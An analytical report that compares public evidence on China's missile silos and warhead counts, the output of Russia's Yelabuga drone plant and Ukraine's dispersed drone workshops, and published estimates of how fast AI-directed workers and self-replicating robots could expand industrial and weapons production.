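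A new kind of silo has made the count even less certain. In July 2026 Eli Tirk of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's university, reported two structures at the Jilantai training area that matched no known type. The War Zone's *Mysterious Rectangle Silos Emerge At Sprawling Chinese Missile Test Base* quotes his view that they are a fixed launch system that appears able to fire several missiles. If he is right and China builds more, the number of silos will no longer set an upper limit on the number of missiles. But two structures at a test base may never lead to wider deployment, and Tirk was giving his own opinion, not the US government's.

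Counting the silos has not shown why China wants them, either. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports that China repeated in a November 2025 policy paper its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep them "at the minimum level required for national security". China has never defined that minimum. More silos would help its missiles survive an attack, which fits the stated policy, but they would also give its leaders more options in a crisis over Taiwan. China has not denied building the three fields, but it has said little about them.

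### Warhead counts and forecasts

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, close to the Pentagon's figure. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because their estimate depends on evidence, mainly from the Pentagon, that China's new silos hold missiles. They could reach a total above 600 from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to those silos. Without those warheads, the total would be nearer 460. They warn that published estimates often build on each other, sometimes without the reader's knowledge.

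The table shows what the Pentagon said in its annual reports about the size of the stockpile and its future growth.

| Report | Warheads at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | at least double within ten years |
| 2021 | – | up to 700 by 2027, 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | over 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | over 500 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | over 600 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
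| 2025 | low 600s | over 1,000 by 2030 |

The first forecast was far too low. By the Pentagon's own count, the stockpile doubled in about two years. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon apparently based its later forecasts on the assumption that the growth between 2019 and 2023 would continue, which gives about 1,000 warheads in 2030 and 1,500 in 2035. It dropped the 2035 figure from its reports after 2022. To get from 620 warheads in the middle of 2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2030, China would have to add about 84 a year. If the Pentagon's estimates are right, China added roughly 100 a year between 2022 and 2024 but very few in the following year.

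Older American forecasts predicted rapid growth in decades when China's arsenal grew little. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China had 150 to 360 warheads and might have more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it forecast over 460 for 2020, more than twice the number that the Pentagon announced in 2020. The Pentagon then expected only moderate growth just as the build-up was accelerating.

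### The claim that tunnels hid 3,000 warheads

The highest well-known estimate of China's warheads came from outside the government. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, presented a study he had prepared with his students. Chinese state media had reported that the country's missile forces had dug about 5,000 kilometres of tunnels. Karber suggested China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when most public estimates were no higher than a few hundred.

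The tunnels were real, but they were poor evidence for the figure of 3,000. China uses tunnels to protect mobile missile launchers, and Kristensen and colleagues write that scattering launchers through mountain tunnels makes it impossible for an enemy to destroy all of them. A country with few missiles has even more reason to hide them well than one with thousands, so the length of the tunnels reveals very little about how much is inside. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the figure to an essay, not to any estimate based on the tunnels. The essay had circulated on the internet since the mid-1990s and had no reliable source.

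The strongest objection to Karber's figure of 3,000 warheads is that China seems to have had too little plutonium and highly enriched uranium to make that many. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the 1980s. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this could support about 1,000 warheads. Such estimates can be badly wrong, and the American estimate for Soviet uranium was off by a factor of about two. But an error that large would raise the limit for China only to about 2,000 warheads. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s. If that was roughly right, Karber's figure was more than ten times too high.

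The limit on materials will be harder to use in future. China has not reported its stocks of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. It is building two reactors at Xiapu, on the southeast coast, that could by some estimates produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 warheads at 2.9 kilograms each. China says the reactors are for civilian use only, and other countries have had serious trouble running reactors of this type reliably.

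## Drone production in Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia builds most of its long-range attack drones at one plant near Yelabuga, a city in Tatarstan about 1,100 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. It fires the drones at Ukraine almost every night, and Ukrainians count them and collect the wreckage. Researchers can check satellite images of the plant against this evidence, which nobody has for China's missile factories. Ukraine makes far more drones than the Yelabuga plant does, but most are small and come from many workshops at secret addresses.

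The plant is in an industrial park called Alabuga, the Tatar name for the city. Its best-known product is the Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target and explodes.

### Two halls begun for another purpose

Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026) used satellite images to trace the plant's history in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Work on two halls of 38,000 square metres each had begun by about March 2021, almost a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The outsides were largely complete by April 2022. In August, when the first Iranian drones reportedly reached Russia, builders began paving around the halls and trucks brought in equipment.

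Russia had therefore finished the most visible stage of construction before it had any Iranian drones to copy. The halls were built for an earlier project, so an analyst who watched their construction could not have recognised them as a drone factory.

Outsiders still found out about the factory quickly. In November 2022 the *Washington Post*, citing Western officials, reported that Iran would help Russia build drones. The White House publicly identified the two halls in early 2023, according to Albright, Burkhard and Cheng in *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*. Fitting-out had started in August 2022, so the public detection lag was about three months for the project and roughly half a year for its location. Satellite images showed signs of regular production only in September 2023, so the factory was publicly known before it was fully operating.

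The plant then grew fast. By early 2026 CSIS counted up to 116 buildings, including warehouses and housing. It put the area at 2.82 million square metres "of space", which must be mostly land rather than floor space. The halls and warehouses whose sizes the study gives add up to about 323,000 square metres, roughly a ninth of that.

CSIS's dates also imply long gaps between finishing a building's walls and starting regular production in it: about 17 months for the first two halls and 9 to 12 months for three later groups of buildings. A rival who noticed a new roof would have had most of a year's warning. The true gaps may be shorter, since CSIS had to judge from outside when work inside had started.

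Construction has continued since the study. *Imaginile din satelit arată cum s-a extins în ultimul an zona „Alabuga”* (Digi24), which relays a Radio Free Europe analysis, reports that the industrial park grew by about 340 hectares between May 2025 and May 2026. In April 2026, builders also started work on more than 450 hectares across a nearby motorway. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reported another five production halls in September 2026.

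### What the signs outside the halls revealed

The security wall was the best guide to which buildings made drones. Builders started the wall around the two original halls in summer 2023. Two more halls went up just west of it in 2024, and in February 2025 builders extended the wall around them. CSIS took this as a clear sign that these halls made drones too.

The exact dates are less certain. CSIS reports that the wall was complete by September 2023, but Albright and colleagues still saw a gap in one corner in an image from late November. The same image showed rows of pillars for one or two new buildings west of the wall, about four months before work began there according to CSIS.

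Covered walkways revealed similar information because they connected buildings that belonged together, though they also kept workers dry and hid them from satellites. By November 2024 they ran from the main halls to others about a kilometre away. Three times in 2024, builders put up short stretches of walkway beside one hall and took them down within weeks. CSIS offers no explanation for this.

In June and July 2023 workers hung metal netting over the two main roofs to protect them from Ukrainian drones. Netting also shows analysts which roofs the owner thinks are worth protecting. It was most informative about a pair of large buildings just east of the main halls. They had stood there since 2019, but for years nothing visible tied them to drone production. Then a covered walkway appeared along one side, and in November 2025 workers began to put what looked like netting over the roofs. CSIS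 now thinks there is a better than even chance that the buildings are heavily involved in making drones. If Russia had left the roofs bare, analysts would have had much less reason to suspect the buildings.

Parked cars, trucks and tyre tracks in the snow showed that people were working at the plant and that goods were moving. In the image from late November 2023, the car park was about two-thirds full. Every visible building in the industrial park had thick snow on its roof except the two drone halls, which had only a thin layer. Albright and colleagues concluded that heat from inside had melted the rest, since nobody was likely to have cleared such large roofs by hand. Snow still covered one row of small rooms, which leaked floor plans identified as engine test cells, so engine testing may have stopped at the time.

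An earth-covered storage building, finished by September 2025, suggested that explosives were stored there, because builders use this design to contain a blast. It was the only one in the area, and CSIS thought it might hold warheads. A second was under construction by February 2026.

The dormitories were a sign of future growth. In CNN's *Russia lifts lid on secretive drone factory*, Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues (2025) counted 15 dormitory-type buildings in February 2025 and at least 104, finished or being built, on 12 July. More than half of the construction visible that day had appeared since 9 June. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has followed the plant since 2022, estimated that the buildings could eventually house 40,000 workers. CSIS later counted 67 finished housing units with room for about 20,000. In November 2025 Ukrainian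 military intelligence claimed that Russia was recruiting 12,000 North Koreans for the park. The housing fits this claim, but as CSIS points out, pictures of dormitories cannot show who lives there or what work the residents do.

None of these signs shows how many drones the plant makes. CSIS states that "imagery alone cannot confirm production rates" or the types of drone made there. Floor space would have been a poor guide to output. In 2023 the plant had two main halls with 76,000 square metres and made perhaps 256 drones a month. Later images show 323,000 square metres of halls and warehouses, which would imply about 1,090 drones a month if output had grown in proportion. CSIS mentions reports of more than 5,500. If those reports are right, the estimate from floor space would have been about a fifth of the true figure. Faster work, extra shifts and parts from other factories could all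 raise output without new buildings, and some of the drones may be cheap decoys that take little effort to make.

### What leaks and wreckage added

Russia tried to hide what the plant made. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found that the project was listed in documents as motorboat manufacturing. Recruiters told students and foreign workers about the M5 but not the Geran-2. The M5 is a reconnaissance drone that a different company made in the same building and advertised for civilian use.

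This cover story failed because documents leaked. The *Washington Post* obtained papers setting out the contract with Iran, under which the plant was to supply 6,000 drones by September 2025. According to Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023), the plant would first assemble 600 drones from Iranian parts, then build 1,332 with its own airframes by February 2024, and then 4,068 more with locally made engines. Leaked floor plans showed that one of the plant's two halls made only Shaheds and that the other made them in part of its space. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga’s Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024) used a further set of slides, which showed that the company wanted far more warheads, and deadlier ones, than it had first ordered from Iran.

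Serial numbers on drone wreckage provided a check on the contract. Most of the Russian-made drones had numbers that began with the Cyrillic letter Ы. Number 2 turned up in early July 2023, number 89 in early August and number 421 in late October. Long War Journal inferred that Russia had made at least 420 drones, or about 3.5 a day.

The German tank formula gives an estimate of about 560 drones from these three numbers (421 + 421/3 − 1). But this estimate is unreliable, because Russia was firing the drones roughly in the order it built them. It may also miss a second series, since at least one Russian drone had a serial number that began with K. Long War Journal was right to treat 420 as a minimum. It noted that the plant was about half a year behind schedule if it had made no more than that.

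### Inferring output from launches

*Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion by counting launches. Ukraine's air force had recorded about 4,000 by the end of 2023. Subtracting the 1,100 drones that Russia fired before the plant delivered any, and the 600 from Iranian kits, left 2,300 for April to December. That was 256 a month, compared with the 148 required by the contract. From January to August 2024 Russia launched another 3,550, or 444 a month, compared with a planned 226. By this count, the plant had met its target of 6,000 about a year early.

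The method counts every launch as a newly built drone, but Russia does not launch drones as steadily as a factory builds them. It launched 426 in July 2024, 790 in August and 1,131 in the first 26 days of September. The plant is very unlikely to have tripled its output in two months. Russia may have been drawing on a stockpile, and it had also begun launching decoys along with the real drones. The main decoy, the Gerbera, is cheap, made of plywood and foam, and looks like a Shahed to air defences.

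Decoys soon made up a large share of recorded launches. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated that only about a third were real Shaheds, but called this number "extremely uncertain". A January 2026 *Business Insider* article, reprinted in part by the Bulgarian newspaper *Trud*, put the usual share of attack drones at between half and four-fifths. By these estimates, 5,000 launches in a month could include anywhere from about 1,700 to 4,000 attack drones.

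### The director's boast

In July 2025 the Russian Defence Ministry's television channel showed the inside of the plant for the first time. The footage included rows of finished drones and workers making engines. The engines surprised several experts, who had not known whether Russia could make its own. Albright had expected the plant only to assemble parts from elsewhere, but said it might have a small foundry.

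The plant's director, Timur Shagivaleev, told the interviewer that the plant had originally planned to make several thousand Gerans and now made nine times more than that. He didn't say over what period. If he meant the monthly rates in the Iranian contract, nine times the plan would be about 1,300 to 2,000 a month. Russia launched nearly 5,500 drones of all types the month before. If a third of these were real Shaheds, that would be about 1,800, which is within that range. But this comparison relies on a guess about what he meant, and the share of decoys is very uncertain.

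Shagivaleev also claimed that production was completely local, with engines made from aluminium bars and fuselages from carbon fibre. Sebastian and colleagues suggest that the programme may have been an advertisement for foreign buyers, which would have given him reason to exaggerate. Ukrainian officials say that most critical components still come from abroad.

### Comparing the output estimates

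The highest numbers come from Ukrainian officials, and most are for Russia as a whole. In January 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, the head of Ukraine's armed forces, said that Russia could make 404 Shahed-type drones "of various types" a day. He did not say whether this included decoys. In August Vadym Skibitskyi, the deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's missile plan is on track* that Russia planned to make 11,000 drones that month. RBC-Ukraine's Ukrainian-language summary lists the nine types in this total, including three kinds of Gerbera.

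According to the agency's figures in UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia*, Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4s and Geran-5s and 2,800 Geran-2s a month that August. By October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026), Russia was making about 4,000 of the jet-powered drones and 2,000 Geran-2s a month, out of a total of 10,000 drones that included decoys and reconnaissance drones.

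| Date | What the figure covers | Kind of figure | Drones a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Shaheds with Yelabuga airframes | Contract plan | 148 | Albright and colleagues |
| July–October 2023 | Geran-2s in the Ы series | Minimum output | 105 | Long War Journal |
| April–December 2023 | Yelabuga Shaheds | Output inferred from launches | 256 | Albright and colleagues |
| 2024 | Yelabuga Shaheds | Contract plan | 226 | Albright and colleagues |
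| January–August 2024 | Yelabuga Shaheds | Output inferred from launches | 444 | Albright and colleagues |
| January–September 2024 | Yelabuga Shaheds | Reported output | over 630 | Sebastian and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Yelabuga Gerans | Director's statement | 1,300–2,000, if he meant monthly rates | Sebastian and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Shahed types, all Russia | Claimed output or capacity | about 12,100 | Syrskyi, in *Trud* |
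| March 2026 | Yelabuga drones, types not given | "Reportedly" output | over 5,500 | CSIS |
| August 2026 | Nine types with decoys, all Russia | Plan | 11,000 | RBC-Ukraine |
| August 2026 | Geran-2, -4 and -5, all Russia | Claimed output | 5,800 | UNN |
| October 2026 | All long-range types, all Russia | Claimed output | 10,000 | The New Voice of Ukraine |

If output rose from 256 drones a month in 2023 to 5,500 in March 2026, it doubled about every seven months. That is similar to the growth in German fighter production that the Allies missed in early 1944. But the 2023 and 2026 figures may not cover the same kinds of drone, and decoys could account for much of the apparent growth.

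The figure of 5,500 also changed as other writers repeated it, so a reader might mistake four different claims for agreement among four sources. CSIS wrote that the plant was reportedly producing more than 5,500 units a month. FlightGlobal's *Russia scales Yelabuga UAV facility to 116 buildings* turned this output figure into an estimate of maximum capacity, saying the plant might be capable of up to 5,500. In September 2026 The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* described it as a reported capacity of more than 5,500. UNN gives about the same number for the whole country's output in March 2026, though it may have had another source.

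Figures for all of Russia include drones made at plants other than Yelabuga. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* summarises documents that Reuters had seen from Kupol, a company in Izhevsk. Kupol made 2,000 Garpiya drones, another Shahed type, in 2024 and expected to make over 6,000 in 2025. The 2025 forecast is about 500 a month, from a plant that has had far less public attention than Yelabuga.

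Order figures can mislead in a similar way. In June 2026 Skibitskyi said that Russia's state order for Shahed-type drones had risen from about 12,000 in 2024 to more than 100,000 for 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *У РФ оборонне замовлення на 2026 рік БпЛА типу Shahed*. He said that the later figure included Gerberas, but did not say so of the earlier one. Ukrainian intelligence had reported that the Yelabuga plant was aiming to make 10,000 Gerberas in 2024. The stated orders grew more than eightfold, but if the 2024 figure left out these Gerberas, the comparable growth was closer to fivefold.

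Syrskyi's figure of 404 drones a day was probably a peak rate or a capacity, with average output well below it. At that rate, Russia would have made about 85,600 drones from January to July 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile* puts launches at about 4,450 in January, a record 8,150 in May and nearly 5,000 in July. Even if Russia had matched the May record in all seven months, it would have launched only about 57,000. The same article gives a stock of 6,200 Gerans in August, which leaves at least 22,000 drones unaccounted for. Decoys in storage may explain part of the gap, since the stock figure covers only Gerans, and other drones may have crashed early or gone elsewhere.

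Skibitskyi says that his agency has documentary evidence of Russian production plans. If so, it may know far more about the plant than any satellite could show. Outsiders cannot check this, and Ukraine has an interest in persuading its allies to send more air defences. The agency does not always report growth. In August Skibitskyi said that Russia had made fewer drones in July because it was switching to jet-powered models. A count of Geran-2s alone would have shown output falling by almost 30 percent between August and October, while the total number of Gerans rose slightly.

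### Building underground

*Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (The New Voice of Ukraine, September 2026) reported about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops at the site, slightly more than the area of one of the original halls. Satellite images had shown the workshops during construction. They were meant to protect production from Ukrainian strikes, which had reached the park at least three times by July 2025.

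Covering a workshop with earth may hide some later signs of activity, such as melted snow on a roof, but not the workshop's existence or size once someone has photographed the excavation. Workers and materials also still need a way in. Russia dug its workshops at one of the most closely watched industrial sites in the world, and would have had to dig them where nobody was looking to conceal them completely.

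### Ukraine's workshops

Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, or about 13,700 a day, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. The figure presumably comes from Ukrainian officials, and the website doesn't break it down by type. It isn't comparable to Russia's 10,000 a month, which covers only long-range drones and their decoys. Most Ukrainian drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by video into a target near the front. Syrskyi said in January 2026 that the two countries were level in their output of drones other than the Shahed types, so Russia must also be making millions of small ones.

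Workers can assemble a small quadcopter at a bench from a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera and some electronics, so they don't need a large hall. Ukrainian producers range from sizeable companies to volunteers at home, and the companies often spread their work over several rented buildings and keep the addresses secret. Nobody has published a reliable count of these workshops, but if a typical one made 15,000 drones a year (50 a day on 300 days), Ukraine would need about 330 of them to make five million a year. If Russia found and destroyed one every week for a year, and none reopened, Ukraine would lose about 16 percent of its capacity. A single successful attack on the main halls at Yelabuga could do Russia more harm than that year of attacks would do Ukraine.

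Russia is searching for Ukraine's arms plants. Skibitskyi said in August 2026 that Russia was concentrating its strikes on Ukraine's defence industry, along with logistics, ports and energy. In July it had fired 153 cruise missiles and 198 ballistic and hypersonic ones. Russia's Defence Ministry often announces that it has hit drone workshops but rarely offers evidence that outsiders could check. Ukraine seldom confirms such losses, because doing so would help Russia choose its next target.

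There is therefore very little public evidence about what Russia knows. A strike on a building shows at most that someone in Russia thought it worth a missile. The building may have been a drone workshop, a workshop that had already moved out, or an ordinary warehouse. Russia may also have found many more addresses through informants and intercepted messages but be saving its missiles for larger targets. The best evidence that Russia has not found enough workshops is Ukraine's output, which reached millions of drones in the fourth year of the war. But Russia may have found many workshops that were cheap to replace.

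Ukraine has mainly tried to hide where it makes drones. Russia knows that the industry exists and what it is for, and Ukrainian officials talk openly about its output, partly to attract money and encourage the public. Ukraine's experience shows that a country can protect production by dispersing it, but not that it could produce millions of drones without a rival noticing, since Russian soldiers encounter Ukrainian drones every day.

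Dispersal probably makes quality harder to control. A single plant can test every batch of motors and correct a fault on all its lines at once. Hundreds of workshops must each do their own testing or rely on someone else's, and a bad batch of batteries may reach many of them before anyone connects the failures. Units at the front may also receive drones that look alike but use different radios or spare parts. There are no public figures on the size of these problems in Ukraine. German aircraft makers, whose products were much larger, needed about 20 percent more workers when they dispersed production. The increase in labor is probably smaller for quadcopters, because a whole drone fits on one bench and half-finished drones need not travel between sites.

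Supply is a more serious weakness. Five million quadcopters need 20 million motors, and those motors need permanent magnets. China produces 90 to 98 percent of these magnets, according to Vision of Humanity. Ukraine's workshops are spread out, but many of their parts come from the same few places. Chinese export controls could therefore slow production at hundreds of workshops, even if Russia never located them.

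### Plant size and product size

A Geran-2 is about 3.5 metres long and 2.5 metres across the wings. At 5,500 drones a month, Yelabuga would make about 180 a day, which would cover about 1,600 square metres of floor if they were all Geran-2s. A small quadcopter is perhaps 30 centimetres across, so the 13,700 that Ukraine makes in an average day would cover only about 1,200 square metres in a single layer, and would fit in a large shop if stacked ten high. A Geran-2 also needs space for moulding its airframe, fitting its engine and storing its warhead, and Russia found it convenient to put most of this work in one place.

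Yelabuga was therefore easy to see because the drones are fairly large and Russia gathered thousands of workers there to build them. Russia could have spread the workers across existing halls in a dozen cities, with no common wall, walkways or new dormitories. Kupol's work in Izhevsk suggests that at least some production can go on elsewhere while attracting much less attention. But spreading production out would have made it harder to train so many new workers and expand so quickly, and Russia seems to have valued speed more than secrecy.

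In both countries, a supplier may know more about drone production than any other outsider. Skibitskyi says that Russia depends entirely on China for the engines of its jet-powered Gerans, which cost about $35,000 to $40,000 each. At 3,000 drones a month, the engines would cost $105 million to $120 million a month. The engines' seller can count Russia's jet drones from its orders, without observing the factories.

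## How fast AI could expand robot and weapons production

The drone plant at Yelabuga may have doubled its output about every seven months with human managers and workers. AI could speed up such growth by running factories and directing workers better, or by controlling robots that replace the workers and build more robots. Neither has happened on a large scale, so every estimate of how fast production could grow depends on current output, past mobilizations or economic models.

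### Present robot output

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly industry could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. They assumed that human engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion, and they left out robots that build other robots. Their estimate is therefore a baseline for growth without much help from AI.

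| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

Humanoid robot production is growing fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. It started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Chinese firms were moving to industrial production but still had to show that the robots could work reliably and cheaply.

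Published counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely, even though companies sell the robots openly. IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* puts 2025 shipments at 13,317, 17 percent below Epoch's figure. For the first half of 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports an industry official's claim that China shipped more than 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a figure of more than 22,000. The Vietnamese newspaper article *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (An ninh Thủ đô) cites a research firm's worldwide count of 19,100.

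The highest of these counts is more than twice the lowest. The counters may define a humanoid or a shipment differently, and an industry body has some reason to prefer a large number. Forecasters have struggled too. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000. If the industry official was right, China had shipped four-fifths of that number by the end of June.

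### Growth after a sudden rise in demand

Denain and Rivière looked at past surges to estimate how much faster production could grow in an emergency. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand jumped.

| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
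| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They took 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, excluding rubber, which was higher, and drones, which were lower. They then multiplied current growth rates by these numbers. Quadruped output, for instance, grows about 2.3-fold a year, so multiplying by 2.2 gives fivefold annual growth, or a doubling time of five months. For drones, arms and wheeled robots, they estimated doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

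This is only a rule of thumb, because there is no strong reason why a surge should multiply an industry's earlier growth by a fixed amount. The drone ratio also looks too low for a war in which Ukraine went from small workshops to millions of drones a year, perhaps because worldwide totals dilute the Ukrainian increase. But the wartime growth rates are well supported. American tank output rose nearly 90-fold from 1940 to 1943, doubling about every five and a half months. Weapons production can grow this fast without AI when a country starts with few weapons plants and a large civilian industry that it can convert.

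### Factories and gears

Output cannot rise much above its earlier trend until new factories open. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese robot factory would take six to nine months with unlimited money, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Western firms could save time by converting car plants. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicle production.

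The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in Epoch's calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times the output of 2025. To build that many, robot makers would have to buy every reducer, including those that other machines now use.

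Suppliers can expand because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 under existing plans and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Fewer could be built if they had very dexterous hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most of the industry copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

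Any one country probably faces tighter limits than the world as a whole. According to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. American-made components also rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials, so an American build-up could stall for lack of parts that are plentiful worldwide.

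Denain and Rivière considered both factories and parts to estimate how much production could grow if demand surged at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Drone output could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting hard limits, because producers can start in ordinary workshops and need few scarce parts. A rival worried about the next few years therefore has more reason to watch drones than humanoids.

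### Tenfold output from human workers

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to bring much faster growth. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by a research group as a rough note for discussion, they argue that AI would first raise output by directing human workers. Cameras and microphones could let an AI system watch each worker and give advice, while other systems planned whole factories. They multiply three gains:

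- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, because the top firms are about that far above the mean.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

This probably counts some gains twice, since a top firm is productive partly because it has good workers. In comments on the forum LessWrong, some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and many office workers might prefer unemployment benefits to a factory job.

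The gain from better management may be much smaller than threefold. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. It attributes only a third of the spread between plants to factors AI could plausibly supply, such as management and training. Closing a third of a 50 percent gap would raise average output by about 17 percent. The two sources may define productivity differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

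Making ten times as much would also require roughly ten times the steel and electricity, however well AI directed the workers. This is a serious obstacle to a tenfold rise in output across a whole economy. It matters less for weapons production, which normally uses a small share of a large country's materials, so a government could multiply weapons output by diverting supplies from civilian industry.

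### Robots that build robots

Once robots could do all the physical work in factories, they could make more robots without waiting for more human workers. Forethought used two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots would double at first.

One estimate starts from the value that American manufacturing added in 2022, which was about 48 percent of the value of its physical capital. If all of that added value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that AI management could make this two to four times faster, and conclude that the capital would double in about a year or less.

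The other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than the robots' earnings alone would allow. But building new factories every five months would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because they assume that cheap AI replaces human engineers and managers.

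In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and a colleague discuss the case for production doubling every week. They support such speeds mainly by analogy with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, but no engineer has designed a factory that copies itself that fast. They give this analogy less weight than other methods, and one passage says that the first doublings would take "a few years". They expect growth to speed up later as robots become cheaper to make.

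Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses much more detailed evidence. The American government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Other tables show how much equipment each industry owns. Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and every industry's surplus went into more machines, factories and materials.

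Suppose an economy has 100 machines, which together can replace whatever wears out and add new machines at a rate of 61 a year. The new machines also start producing, so the stock grows continuously at a rate of 0.61 a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, by 0.61 gives a doubling time of 1.1 years. Binder calculates growth for hundreds of industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, he adds more realistic costs one by one. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

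| What the calculation includes | Factories run as now | Factories staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installation | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots makes surprisingly little difference to how fast industry as a whole can grow. Binder's $30,000 robot, replacing labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, would pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy would still need about a year to double because it must also build steelworks, machine tools and power stations.

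Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output, but about 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* finds that energy production could not double within the first two years of full automation, even if all output beyond present consumption went into growth. Binder's August essay estimates that electricity production would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot output would still rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, because robots use only a small share of the economy's materials.

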